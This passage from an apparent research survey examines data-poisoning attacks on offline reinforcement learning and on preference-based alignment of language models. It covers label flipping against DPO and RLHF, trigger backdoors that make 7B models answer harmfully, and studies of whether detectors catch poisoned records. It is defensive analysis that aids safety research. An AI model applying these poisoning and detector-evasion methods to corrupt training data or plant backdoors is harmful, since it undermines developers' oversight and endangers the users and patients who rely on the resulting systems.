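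A fall of 343% would turn an estimate of 10 into −24. The Cartpole error is so large because PDIS multiplies one probability ratio per step. The evaluated policy always takes its preferred action. The policy that collected the data chose at random between two actions 5% of the time, so it took the preferred action in 97.5% of steps, and the correct ratio for that action is about 1.03. If altered states lead the evaluator to estimate the 97.5% probability as 50%, the ratio becomes 2, and after 30 such steps the weight exceeds a billion. WIS divides by the sum of the weights, so its estimate always stays within the range of the recorded returns. Lobo and colleagues suggest that this normalisation helps most when rewards are spread evenly over an episode. It did not protect WIS in Mountain Car, and every estimator had an error above 25% in at least one task.

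The attacker could make sizeable changes to individual records. The limit was half of $\sigma$, which Lobo and colleagues compute as the root-mean-square distance between the states of two records, so the attacker could move a patient's recorded state halfway to that of a typical other patient. In Cartpole and Mountain Car, the altered states appear to be features from inside a neural network, so a real attacker would have to find sensor readings that produce them. The share of altered records is unclear. The results list $\alpha$ as 1.0, which would mean every record, while the paper's summary gives 3% to 5%. The lower share is probably right, because a separate HIV test with 5% altered produced an error of 334% for BRM.

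Choosing influential records mattered less than changing records in the right direction. In the cancer and HIV tasks, the attack was almost as effective on randomly chosen records, whereas changing records in random directions had little effect. Data from a more random policy made some estimators more vulnerable. When the share of random actions in the HIV data rose from 5% to 25%, the error of WDR grew from 118% to 1,489%. The error of WIS stayed close to zero in both cases, but these tests did not cover an attacker who alters the returns of the few episodes with large weights.

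#### A bad policy that nobody had to train

Research on treatment policies produces many candidates that are worse than current practice, and evaluation is supposed to reject them. An attacker who wants a hospital to use a bad policy can wait for such a candidate and alter the hospital's evaluation data. The training data, the algorithm and the policy are all genuine, so examining them would reveal no tampering. The same method could make a hospital reject a good policy, perhaps one from the attacker's competitor.

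An error in estimating a policy's value changes which policy is chosen only if it is large enough to reverse their ranking. If the clinicians' policy is worth 0.3 and the candidate 0.2, the attacker must inflate the candidate's estimate by more than 50%. The upward errors in the cancer task were at most 11%, too small to reverse this ranking. The large errors in the HIV task were downward, so the strongest medical result concerns rejecting a good policy. Lobo and colleagues did not test whether an attack would reverse a choice between two policies.

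A hospital also does not have to act on an estimate alone. *Preventing relapse in ulcerative colitis remission maintenance* treats its learned prescription policy as a hypothesis to be tested in a prospective clinical study before routine use. Such a study would show how patients actually fare, but a false estimate could still expose its participants to a bad policy.

Estimators can also limit the effect of false data. Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, analyse the median-of-means estimator for policy evaluation with corrupted data. This estimator splits the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of the averages. If false records affect two of nine groups, the median still lies within the range of the seven clean averages. Their setting is easier than a hospital's in one respect, because the learner collects its data by following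 the policy it is evaluating.

### Damage that begins with fine-tuning

Developers sometimes train an agent offline first and then let it continue to learn from its own experience, which is called online fine-tuning. In *Poisoning Offline Reinforcement Learning to Promote Distributional Shift in Online Finetuning*, Yu, Kang and Zhang design an attack on this procedure. The attack is meant to let the agent perform normally when offline training ends, then make it lose as much return as possible, for as long as possible, early in fine-tuning. If the damage appeared sooner, the developer might discard the agent before fine-tuning began.

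Their attacker changes only rewards. If $\delta$ is the list of changes and $Q_\delta$ the Q function that the victim learns from the altered data, the problem is

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\big[Q_\delta(s,a)\big] - \beta\, J(Q_\delta),$$

with limits on the average and largest changes to the selected rewards. The states $s$ come from the dataset, but the actions $a$ are random and may not appear in it. $J$ is the penalty from CQL, which the victim uses offline. It grows when other actions look good compared with those the policy would choose. The attacker therefore tries to raise the value of every action without changing which one looks best. The agent's return appears nowhere in the formula, so this objective is a proxy for the two goals.

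An example with three actions, X, Y and Z, shows why inflated values do no harm until fine-tuning. The victim has plenty of data on X but little on Y and Z, so its clean estimates for Y and Z are pessimistic. The attack adds 9 to every estimate.

| Action | True value | Clean estimate | Poisoned estimate | Poisoned estimate after more experience with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 10 | 19 | 10 |
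| Y | 5 | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |

The poisoned agent still chooses X when offline training ends. During fine-tuning it tries X repeatedly, and the genuine rewards lower its estimate of X to 10. Y now looks better, so the agent switches to Y and earns 5, whereas a clean agent would have stayed with X. Once experience corrects the estimate for Y as well, the poisoned agent returns to X. In a task with many states, a wrong action can also lead the agent into situations missing from the dataset, where its estimates are again too high. This mismatch between the dataset and what the agent encounters is called distributional shift, and CQL's pessimism normally helps to limit it.

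Yu and colleagues' attacker does not know the victim's parameters and plans the changes on a substitute agent trained with the same algorithm. They write that the attacker also needs no access to the environment, although their published algorithm includes periodic checks there. The table shows average returns during fine-tuning over five runs. Under "uniform increase", the attacker raises all selected rewards by the same amount.

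| Task | Rewards altered | No attack | Uniform increase | Attack planned on a substitute | Attack planned on the victim itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake (crossing a grid with holes) | 100% | 0.65 | Above 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Hopper | 2% | 3,000 | Almost no effect | 2,600 | 2,000 |
| Walker2d | 2% | 3,200–4,000 | 3,200–4,000 | 2,500 | Not stated |

HalfCheetah's return also fell, but Yu and colleagues do not give a figure. In all four tasks, the poisoned agents performed about as well as clean ones during offline training. In Frozen Lake, reducing the average change from 0.1 to 0.02 hardly weakened the attack, which still brought the return below 0.35.

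Without access to the victim, the attack caused only about 13% damage in Hopper, compared with 33% when the attacker could plan on the victim itself. In Walker2d the return fell from 3,800 to 2,500, but clean agents' returns sometimes dropped to 3,200 too. The attack altered few rewards, but the changes were large. Hopper's genuine rewards lie between 0 and 6, and the attacker could change the selected ones by 4 on average and by up to 5.

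Gong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on clean data barely weakened a backdoor. In Yu and colleagues' attack, performance drops during fine-tuning but recovers if fine-tuning continues long enough. A developer who notices the drop can also go back to the offline policy, which still works. The attack is dangerous until then, because an agent that learns in the real world makes its mistakes on real roads or patients.

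This recovery depends on accurate new experience. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) studies learners whose data remain corrupted during fine-tuning, for example because an attacker alters some observed states or rewards. These learners cannot rely on new records to correct the old ones.

### Learning from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a score. Developers of language models therefore collect datasets in which each record contains a prompt $s$, two responses $a$ and $a'$, and a label $o$, which is 1 if a person preferred $a$ and −1 if they preferred $a'$. In reinforcement learning terms, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

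The usual link between such labels and rewards is the Bradley–Terry model:

$$\Pr(a \text{ preferred to } a') = \sigma\big(r(s,a) - r(s,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, while a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the labels. It then trains a policy to get high rewards from that model without moving too far from a reference policy $\mu$, typically the language model before this stage.

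Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model. It treats $\beta \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}$ as the reward for a response, where $\pi$ is the new policy and $\mu$ is the reference policy, so a response has a high reward if $\pi$ makes it more likely than $\mu$ does. DPO adjusts $\pi$ until these implied rewards fit the labels as well as possible. A smaller $\beta$ lets $\pi$ move further from $\mu$.

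### What one flipped label does

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai study an attacker who can only flip labels in an existing dataset and wants DPO to produce a target policy. The victim policy is log-linear, meaning the probability of each response depends on a weighted sum of fixed features, and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

Training follows the gradient of the loss, to which each comparison contributes. Suppose the current policy implies that a label has probability $p$. The comparison then pushes the weights towards agreement with a strength proportional to $1-p$, because a label that the policy already predicts has little left to teach it. After a flip, the comparison pushes in the opposite direction with a strength proportional to $p$. The total change is proportional to $(1-p)+p = 1$, whatever the policy is. Flipping label $i$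 therefore always adds the same vector to the gradient,

$$v_i = o_i\, \beta\, \big[\psi(s_i,a_i) - \psi(s_i,a_i')\big],$$

where $\psi$ gives the features of a response. Because these vectors do not change during training, the attacker can calculate the effect of a set of flips without training the victim. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the target policy's weights. Training settles where the gradient is zero, so the attacker looks for the smallest set $F$ of flips that satisfies

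$$\Big\|\sum_{i \in F} v_i + g^\dagger\Big\| \le \varepsilon.$$

The smaller the remainder $\varepsilon$, the closer the learned policy is to the target. The task is like choosing coins that add up to an exact amount, except that the amount is a vector. It may have no solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard in general.

If no response's feature vector is longer than 1, each flip shifts the gradient by at most $2\beta$, so the attacker needs at least $(\|g^\dagger\| - \varepsilon)/2\beta$ flips. With $\beta = 0.1$, a gradient of length 10 and no tolerance, that is 50 flips. Yang and colleagues also give conditions that rule out every attack with $K$ flips. Ten flips whose vectors have length 1 could shift the gradient by 10 if they all pointed the same way. If the cosine similarity between every two vectors is between −0.2 and 0.2, the shift cannot exceed about 5.3, so the attacker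 cannot reach any target that requires more. This guarantee covers one named target and does not limit other kinds of damage.

Two search methods have theoretical guarantees. The first recasts the problem as finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in many dimensions. The solution to its objective is the smallest attack if every smaller set of flips leaves a large enough remainder of the target. The second is a greedy method that repeatedly picks the flip that best matches what is left of the target. It finds an attack with $K$ flips, if one exists, when all vectors have equal length, the remainder is small enough and the similarity between any two vectors is below $1/(2K-1)$. That limit is 0.2 for three flips and about 0.05 for ten. In a synthetic test, the greedy method still found most of the correct flips well outside the guaranteed range.

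On 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, both methods found exactly the seven labels that Yang and colleagues had planned to flip. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took 0.00014 seconds. The resulting policy's distance was 0.224 from the clean policy and 0.012 from the target.

However, Yang and colleagues guaranteed that an attack existed by picking labels at random and using the policy that results from flipping them as the target. This tests whether the methods can recover a hidden set of flips, but not whether an attacker could reach a harmful policy chosen in advance. The dataset is also so small that seven labels make up 14% of it. The attack is easy to plan because a flip's effect stays the same throughout training, which is generally not true for policies that are not log-linear.

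### Cheaper flips and invented comparisons

An attacker who already has a working set of label flips can often replace it with a smaller one. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a reward model with fixed features depends on the labels only through certain weighted sums. Suppose there is one feature, and the same response is preferred in three comparisons, leading by 1, 1 and 2 on that feature. Flipping the first two labels changes the sum by as much as flipping the third alone, so both attacks produce the same reward model, but the second needs one flip instead of two.

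Such substitutions are most common when the dataset has many more comparisons than the model has features, and Kusaka and colleagues found the largest reductions in flips in that setting. They can compute the attack with the fewest flips using standard convex optimisation because they allow fractional flips, which correspond to changing the share of annotators who prefer a response. If each comparison has only one label, the attacker has to round to whole flips and may miss the target.

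Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, let the attacker add invented comparisons instead. If the attacker supplies the whole dataset for a log-linear DPO learner and wants to match the target almost exactly, the number required is about

$$\frac{\lambda}{0.28}\, \|\theta^\dagger - \theta_\mu\|^2,$$

where $\theta^\dagger$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the weights of the target and reference policies, and $\lambda$ sets a penalty for moving away from the reference. With $\lambda = 1$, a target at a distance of 10 takes about 360 comparisons, and one at a distance of 20 takes four times as many. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to RLHF as the target moves further from the reference policy.

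When the attacker adds to genuine data, the upper bounds grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. An upper bound shows only that this many false comparisons are enough, although Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing that the attacker needs that many. The lower bound for DPO shrinks as the dataset grows, since genuine comparisons may already favour the target, and it eventually becomes uninformative. The attacker in these proofs can also construct a pair of responses with any desired difference in features and repeat the same comparison many times. With real text, suitable responses may be hard to find, and hundreds of identical records would look odd.

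### Labels compared with rewards

In Ma and colleagues' theory of reward poisoning, an attacker can make a simple tabular victim adopt any target policy, and finding the smallest attack is a convex problem. An attacker who changes preference labels has no such guarantee, because $n$ comparisons allow only $2^n$ possible sets of labels, and perhaps none of them produces the target policy.

The difference also affects how many records the attacker must change. Suppose people compared X with Y 100 times and preferred X in 80 cases. The attacker has to flip 31 labels before Y wins a majority. If the data instead contained 100 rewards for each action, averaging 0.8 for X and 0.2 for Y, raising a single reward for Y by just over 60 would reverse the order. A limit on the size of rewards would prevent this. A reward that large would also be easy to notice, whereas a flipped label looks like an honest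 difference of opinion.

Labels also convey only relative judgements. An attacker who changes only labels cannot directly promote a response that appears in no comparison, and has to rely on features that response shares with others. The amount of poisoning a target requires also depends on the learner. Ma and colleagues' victim requires little if the target actions are nearly as valuable as the best ones. A DPO learner starts from a reference policy, so a target far from that policy can require a lot of poisoning even if people like its responses. Nika and colleagues' attacker can invent any comparison, and so has freedom closer to that of an attacker who sets rewards.

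### Small poisoning rates in language models

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, tested DPO on language models with seven billion parameters, which are much smaller than current leading systems. They used 42,537 comparisons between more and less harmful answers, so a poisoning rate of 0.5% is about 212 records. To create a backdoor, they added a trigger to the end of a prompt and swapped the labels on its two answers, so that the model would give harmful answers on any topic when the trigger appeared.

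They selected records at random or by a score from a model trained on the clean data. The score is highest for comparisons where that model agrees most strongly with the label, so flipping those labels most contradicts what the model has learned. The table shows GPT-4's harmfulness ratings, from 1 to 5, for Llama 2 7B's answers to prompts with the trigger after five passes through the data.

| Poisoning rate | Random records | Records with the highest scores |
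|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning 0.5% of the records had about the same effect when they were selected as poisoning 4% chosen at random. The result varied between models. On Mistral 7B, a second measure of harmfulness, based on a clean reward model, was 1.62 at a poisoning rate of 0.5% and 4.57 at 1%, so 0.5% was not enough for a strong backdoor in that model.

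Pathmanathan and colleagues needed to poison 0.5% of the data to attack DPO, and they contrast this with earlier experiments on PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, which needed at least 4%. DPO also needed 4% to 5% when the poisoned records were chosen at random, so the advantage comes from how the records are selected. Choosing records by a similar score had not helped against PPO. The researchers suspect that training in two stages makes RLHF less sensitive to a few well-chosen records.

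The attack was much harder without a trigger. Altering 25% of the comparisons, chosen by score, did about as much harm as altering 50% at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues consider 25% impractical. An attacker who can flip labels but not edit prompts is limited to this weaker attack.

Selection also requires knowing the victim model. Among the highest-scoring 0.5% of records, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22%, while Llama 2 7B had almost none in common with either. An attacker who selected records for the wrong model could therefore lose much of the benefit of selection.

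Lowering $\beta$ made the backdoor stronger, because the model could then move further from its reference policy. Yang and colleagues' lower bound does not give developers a reason to choose a small $\beta$, although it seems to imply the opposite effect because a smaller $\beta$ weakens each flip. The bound takes $g^\dagger$ as given, but $g^\dagger$ depends on $\beta$.

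## Tests of whether poisoned data can be detected

Most of the attacks described so far would fail if the data owner found and deleted the false records before training. Papers on poisoning often call their attacks stealthy, but they use the word in at least four senses. Few test whether a detector can tell the false records from genuine ones, which matters most to the data owner.

### Four meanings of "stealthy"

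- The attacker changes few records. Liu and colleagues count the smallest number of additions, deletions and alterations that turn the clean dataset $D$ into the poisoned dataset $D'$. They count either whole episodes or single records.
- Each change is small. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, the source of the CSDPC attack, requires $\|\zeta\|_\infty < \eta\,\|s\|_\infty$. Here $\zeta$ is the change to a state $s$, the double bars mean the largest entry in absolute value, and $\eta$ is usually 0.05.
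- The agent performs normally in ordinary tests. A simple measure is the share of return lost without a trigger, $\big(J(\pi_D) - J(\pi_{D'})\big)/J(\pi_D)$.
- A detector cannot tell false records from genuine ones. A common measure is the AUC, the probability that the detector rates a random false record as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

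The AUC depends on the detector as well as the attack, so a low value for one detector does not rule out a high value for another.

An attack can satisfy one of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records of one sensor reading, normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Two attackers each add a total of 500 to the readings.

| | Add 0.05 to every record | Add 5 to 100 records |
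|---|---|---|
| Share of records changed | 100% | 1% |
| Size of each change | 0.05 | 5 |
| Altered readings beyond ±4 | About 1 in 10,000, as in clean data | About 84 in 100 |
| Shift in the dataset's average | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A check for extreme values finds most of the concentrated attack but none of the spread-out one. Comparing the data's average with the true average reveals both, because the average of 10,000 genuine readings varies by only about 0.01 by chance. But the owner must know from trusted data that the true average is 0. Otherwise the spread-out attack can't be detected, since the data looks exactly like genuine data with an average of 0.05.

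An agent's performance in ordinary tests does not reliably show how much of its training data was altered or whether the changes can be detected. BAFFLE alters 10% of the records, yet most agents trained on the data pass ordinary tests, while CSDPC alters 1% and the agents lose most of their return. Yu and colleagues call their attack on fine-tuning stealthy because offline performance stays intact, but its changes to Hopper rewards can be almost as large as the range of genuine rewards, so a range check might find some of the false ones.

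### BAFFLE and three detectors

Detection studies often report an F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged records that are false, and recall is the share of false records that the detector flags. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

If 100 of 1,000 records are poisoned and a detector flags 120 records, 60 of them correctly, its precision is 50%, its recall is 60% and its F1 score is 0.55. A detector that flags every record has a precision of 10%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 0.18. At a poisoning rate of 10%, an F1 score below about 0.2 is therefore very poor.

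Gong and colleagues tried two detectors that look for false records by examining the trained agent's activations, the numbers that an observation produces inside the agent's neural network. Activation clustering sorts the observations into two groups by their activations and flags the smaller group if it contains less than 35% of them. Spectral detection removes a preset number of observations with the most unusual activations. Gong and colleagues set that number at 1.2 times the actual number of false records, which a real defender would not know.

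| Task | Average F1 score | Highest F1 score for one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.12 | 0.33 (offline SAC, spectral) |
| HalfCheetah | 0.07 | 0.29 (behaviour cloning, spectral) |
| Walker2d | 0.21 | 0.82 (CQL, clustering) |
| Carla-Lane | 0.34 | 1.00 (CQL, clustering) |

The averages combine results from both detectors and nine victim algorithms, and those results vary widely. In Carla-Lane, activation clustering found every false record with no false alarms when the agent used CQL. It also scored 0.94 with IQL and 0.92 with TD3+BC, but 0 with three other algorithms. The false records were of the same kind in each case, so detection depended on the agent's algorithm.

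A defender can train several agents on the suspect data just to inspect it. The defender would not know which agent's flags to trust, but could look for a feature that the flagged records share. In Carla-Lane, that feature would be a white patch in the corner of every flagged image. In Walker2d, the CQL agent's flags were 98.7% correct and covered 70% of the false records. Deleting the flagged records would leave a poisoning rate of about 3%. Gong and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor would survive at that rate.

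Counting repeated values is a much simpler check that might also work, and it doesn't require training an agent. BAFFLE gives every false record in a robot task the same three velocity readings and the same reward, so 100,000 of the million records in HalfCheetah's dataset share the same four values. Each value is unremarkable by itself, but exact repetition on this scale should be rare in continuous measurements.

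Neural Cleanse, the remaining detector, tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained agent. It identified none of the nine poisoned agents in either Hopper or HalfCheetah, and one of nine in each of the other tasks. Gong and colleagues point out that BAFFLE is hard for this method to detect because BAFFLE's trigger does not lead to one specific outcome. The result may therefore not apply to backdoors with a fixed target action.

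The paper's reviewers noted that it lacked tests against the best available defences, so Gong and colleagues added a test of one that projects each observation onto a subspace considered safe before the agent acts. Averaged over eight algorithms, with a trigger at every 20th step, the defence recovered about 16% of the return lost to the trigger in Hopper, 21% in HalfCheetah, 12% in Walker2d and 60% in Carla-Lane. The backdoor still worked in most cases, but this defence does not look for false records, so its results are little evidence of whether such records can be found.

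### A detector that also failed on clean data

CSDPC's developers tested their attack with GradCon, an anomaly detector from computer vision. GradCon's average F1 score over three robot tasks was 12.5% on data poisoned at a rate of 5% and 12.0% on clean data. The developers conclude that the anomalies were almost undetectable, and contrast these scores with GradCon's scores of over 87% on other datasets.

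The comparison is weak evidence of stealth because GradCon may not work on robot records at all, in which case it would miss crude attacks as well as careful ones. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a control, such as a set of robot records with obvious falsehoods that GradCon did detect. High scores on other datasets do not show that GradCon works on this kind of data.

The score for clean data is also hard to interpret. Clean data contains no false records, so no flag can be correct in the usual sense, and the paper does not explain what it counted as correct. It may have counted the records that the attack would later alter. If so, GradCon flagged about 16% of all records, and random flags at that rate would score about 8%. GradCon would then have rated these records as slightly unusual both before and after the attack, which is plausible because CSDPC picks rare sequences.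 The result would show that the alterations did not make the records more unusual by GradCon's measure, but it would not show whether other detectors could detect them.

CSDPC's main results use a poisoning rate of 1%, which would make the false records harder to find by chance. But if the owner can test the agent in a simulator, a loss of more than 80% of its return is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

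### A detector made for sequences

*Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* includes the kind of control that the GradCon test lacks. Its attack, SWAAP, alters the recorded next states. The defender tries to detect this by training a reference model on a million clean records and measuring how far each recorded next state is from the model's prediction. A sequential detector called CUSUM adds up these differences along an episode, so a run of small anomalies can raise an alarm even if no single one would.

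On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, CUSUM had an AUC of 0.864 against a version of SWAAP that did little to resemble clean data, and it caught 40% of the poisoned cases at a false alarm rate of 6%. Against the main version, its AUC was 0.509 and it caught only 8%. On a task with a walking humanoid, its AUC was 0.520 and it caught 10% of the poisoned cases at a false alarm rate of 10%, which is no better than guessing. Because CUSUM detected the cruder attack, its failure against the main version is much better evidence of stealth than GradCon's failure.

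The main version also generally did less damage than versions that put less weight on resembling clean data. It lowered the return by 8% in the pushing task and 11% in the walking task, and by between 4% and 25% across all twelve tasks. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an attack can be hard to detect and moderately damaging, but not the stronger claim that it can be undetectable and cause performance to collapse.

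The paper's overall measure of stealth is the average relative difference between the recorded next states and the reference model's predictions,

$$\delta_d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\|\hat s'_i - s'_i\|}{\|\hat s'_i\|},$$

where $s'_i$ is the next state in record $i$ and $\hat s'_i$ is the prediction. In ten of the twelve tasks the attack raised this average by 0.002 or less. In cheetah-run, a simulated running task, it rose from 0.028 to 0.034, which looks small too. But the attacker changed only 10% of the records, so the difference in those records must have grown by about 0.06 on average, or twice the normal amount. An average over the whole dataset can hide a change that would be visible in individual records.

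TRIM, a defence that repeatedly discards the records furthest from the reference model's predictions, made the SWAAP attack more damaging in the walking task. SWAAP's developers suspect that TRIM removed clean records and kept false ones.

The developers' tests still favour the attacker in one respect, because the attacker has a copy of the reference model, which is the victim's own model before the update. A defender could instead keep a separate reference model that the attacker has never seen. The developers don't rule out stronger detectors or claim that the poisoned model is hard to distinguish from a clean one. In the pushing task, the poisoned model's average prediction error in use was 0.171, compared with 0.080 for the clean model, so a defender who monitored predictions could notice the difference, but only after deployment.

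### Claims of stealth without a detector

Qiu and colleagues write in their abstract that their changes evade "state-of-the-art statistical and spectral defenses", but all the measurements in their paper are returns after the attack, and none test detection.

Qiu and colleagues argue that their method is stealthy because it leaves most records clean, whereas uniform changes across a dataset alter its overall statistics. But concentrating the changes makes individual records stand out more, as in the earlier example of the two attackers, and their method makes the largest changes to the records with the highest temporal-difference errors. A defender could train a Q function on the suspect data and inspect the records with the highest errors. Clean records of surprising events would also have high errors, so only an experiment could show how well this works.

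Zhao and colleagues also ran no anomaly detector on CS-GBA's data. They measure stealth by the agent's return without the trigger. In HalfCheetah, they describe CS-GBA as stealthier than BAFFLE because a CQL agent's return was less than 1% higher under CS-GBA than under BAFFLE. This measures how normal the agent looks in a test, not whether the poisoned records can be detected.

The attack is claimed to bypass the detection mechanisms of pessimistic algorithms such as CQL, but CQL's pessimism affects its value estimates and does not flag records for inspection. A successful attack on CQL shows that the pessimism penalty was too small to stop the agent from learning the bad action. The false records might still be easy to find, because the trigger value does not fit the other readings, and a detector that examined the readings together could look for that mismatch.

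The results that He and colleagues report for SAPA are also scores after an attack. Because the datasets that SAPA targets contain no rewards, a defender has one fewer field to check, but can still inspect the altered actions.

### Checks that use time and physics

Most of the detectors above treat each record as an isolated point, but within an episode, the next state in one record should equal the current state in the following record. If an attacker changes only one copy of a state, a direct comparison finds the mismatch without statistics or trusted data. SWAAP acknowledges this weakness in its basic attack and tests a version, described as weaker, that changes both copies. This version altered 5% of the records in the walking task and lowered the return from 868 to 784. Its average difference from the reference model was 0.102, compared with 0.090 for clean data in the main experiment.

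A more demanding check is whether the recorded action could have produced the recorded next state. CS-GBA replaces the action but keeps the old next state, so a false record pairs one action with the result of another. A defender with a simulator could start it in the recorded state, apply the recorded action and compare the outcome with the recorded next state. BAFFLE and SAPA also replace actions, so a defender could try the same test on them. A hospital cannot rerun a patient's treatment, but it could look for impossible sequences, such as a laboratory value that changes faster than the body allows.

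This check may miss small changes if the defender has to use a learned model. In SWAAP's experiments, the reference models' predictions differed from clean records by about 3% to 9%. Ordinary prediction error of that size could conceal CSDPC's changes of up to 5%, although the two percentages use different measures. The CSDPC paper suggests three defences but does not test them: checking whole sequences for consistency, generating extra data for poorly covered situations, and making learners more cautious about rare sequences.

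### Defences built around trusted data

The simplest comparison with trusted data uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one record changes the hash. Gong and colleagues recommend that data owners publish the hash of each dataset so that users can confirm they have the original file. This gives no protection if the publisher is the attacker, or if the data was already false when the publisher calculated the hash.

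*dataRLsec* (Pandian, 2026) proposes combining hash verification with weighted behaviour cloning, and falsified medical data is one of the risks that motivate it. The weights are density ratios, which compare how likely a record is under two distributions, for example that of trusted data and that of the whole dataset. The learner can then give a suspicious record less influence without having to decide whether it is false. The approach depends on the trusted data covering the same situations as the rest of the dataset, since a genuine record of a rare event could otherwise lose weight too.

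Other recent defences examine the agent after training. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, compare the agent's action probabilities with those of clean agents. At time $t$, the score is

$$\text{BDS}_t = \frac12 \sum_k \left(\frac{p_{t,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2,$$

where $p_{t,k}$ is the probability of action $k$, and $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are its mean and standard deviation in clean runs. If clean agents choose each of two actions with a probability of about 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1, an agent that assigns them 0.8 and 0.2 scores 9. Yu, Yin and colleagues found that backdoors shift these probabilities slightly even when no trigger is present. An agent could therefore earn a normal return and still be detectable.

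Their detector had an AUC above 0.90 in each of four Atari games. When it raises repeated alarms, the defence sometimes replaces the agent's action with one that clean agents usually take at that point. In Breakout, this raised the score under attack from 33 to 518, compared with 445 for the original agent in clean play. The score was 23 with Neural Cleanse and 571 with SHINE, an earlier defence designed for reinforcement learning. Neural Cleanse's failure against BAFFLE is therefore weak evidence that newer defences would also fail.

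Yu, Yin and colleagues did not test BAFFLE or any other poisoned offline dataset, and they leave attackers who try to evade their detector to future work. They also need runs from clean agents to calculate the normal probabilities. A developer whose only dataset may be poisoned has no such agents, and a developer with enough trusted data to train them might do better to train the final agent on that data.

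## Evidence on who could poison a dataset in practice

A real attacker has to obtain the access that researchers can assume in an experiment. *Towards More Practical Threat Models* (2023) compared the assumptions behind the six most studied attacks on AI systems with survey answers from 271 industry practitioners. All six threat models applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that outsiders seldom have.

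The table makes a similar comparison for poisoning. Its last two rows concern preference data. *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who flips labels, and Nika and colleagues study one who adds invented comparisons.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker changes | Victim's algorithm | Budget | Must the attacker be present at deployment? |
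|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward changes, Ma and colleagues | All the data, and the victim's estimate of where actions lead | Rewards | Known exactly | No cap; the attacker seeks the smallest change | No |
| BAFFLE, Gong and colleagues | All the data | States, actions and rewards | Unknown | 10% of records | Yes, to show the trigger |
| Policy contrast, Xu and colleagues | All the data | Rewards | Unknown, but assumed to learn well | Caps on the largest and the total change | No |
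| CSDPC | All the data, or as little as 1% | States and actions | Approximated by training an agent | Usually 1% or 5% of records, with small changes to each | No |
| SAPA, He and colleagues | The data without rewards, plus a few expert records | Actions | Not stated | Not stated | No |
| CS-GBA, Zhao and colleagues | All the data | States, actions and rewards | Unknown | 5% of records | Yes, to show the trigger |
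| Label flipping, Wu and colleagues | All the data or part of it | Preference labels | Known or unknown | A fixed number of labels | No |
| Invented comparisons, Nika and colleagues | All the data, the environment and the reference policy | Adds comparisons | Known | No cap; the attacker adds as few as possible | No |

In most of these studies the attacker sees the whole dataset, even in black-box settings, where the algorithm is unknown. Zhao and colleagues' attacker, for example, trains a stand-in for the victim's Q function on the clean data and uses it to choose both the records to poison and the harmful actions.

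The fields an attacker can alter also limit what the attack can achieve. Xu and colleagues argue that rewards are the easiest field to reach, because outsiders such as users often supply them, while the learner's own system records the states. However, driving datasets typically contain no rewards, as He and colleagues point out. Where rewards exist, falsifying them has no effect on behaviour cloning and cannot create a backdoor unless the trigger already appears in the recorded observations.

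### Attackers who do not know the algorithm

Ma and colleagues' attacker calculates exactly how much the rewards must change for the victim to prefer the target action. Xu and colleagues object that this assumes the victim finds the best policy overall, which pessimistic algorithms do not try to do. They also note that a developer can train on private machines and has no reason to announce the algorithm.

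A precise attack can fail if the attacker guesses the learning algorithm wrong. Suppose a dataset has four records of the target action and 100 of its rival. An attacker who expects the learner to compare plain averages raises the target's apparent value to 0.8, just above the rival's 0.7. A pessimistic learner that subtracts one over the square root of the number of records from each average would score the target at 0.3 and the rival at 0.6, and choose the rival.

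An attacker who doesn't know the algorithm therefore needs a goal that follows from something many learners have in common. Xu and colleagues rely on the fact that efficient algorithms tend to find nearly the best policy the data supports. BAFFLE relies on learners repeating recorded actions that seem to earn high rewards, and CSDPC relies on their need for coverage. All three attacks aim for low return, with or without a trigger. Many different policies produce low return, so the attacker has room for error. CSDPC still cut AWAC's return in Walker2d by 85% when the attacker's features did not match the victim's.

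A black-box attacker can still aim for a target policy, but needs a budget large enough to give the target action a wide margin and many supporting records.

### Attackers who see little of the data

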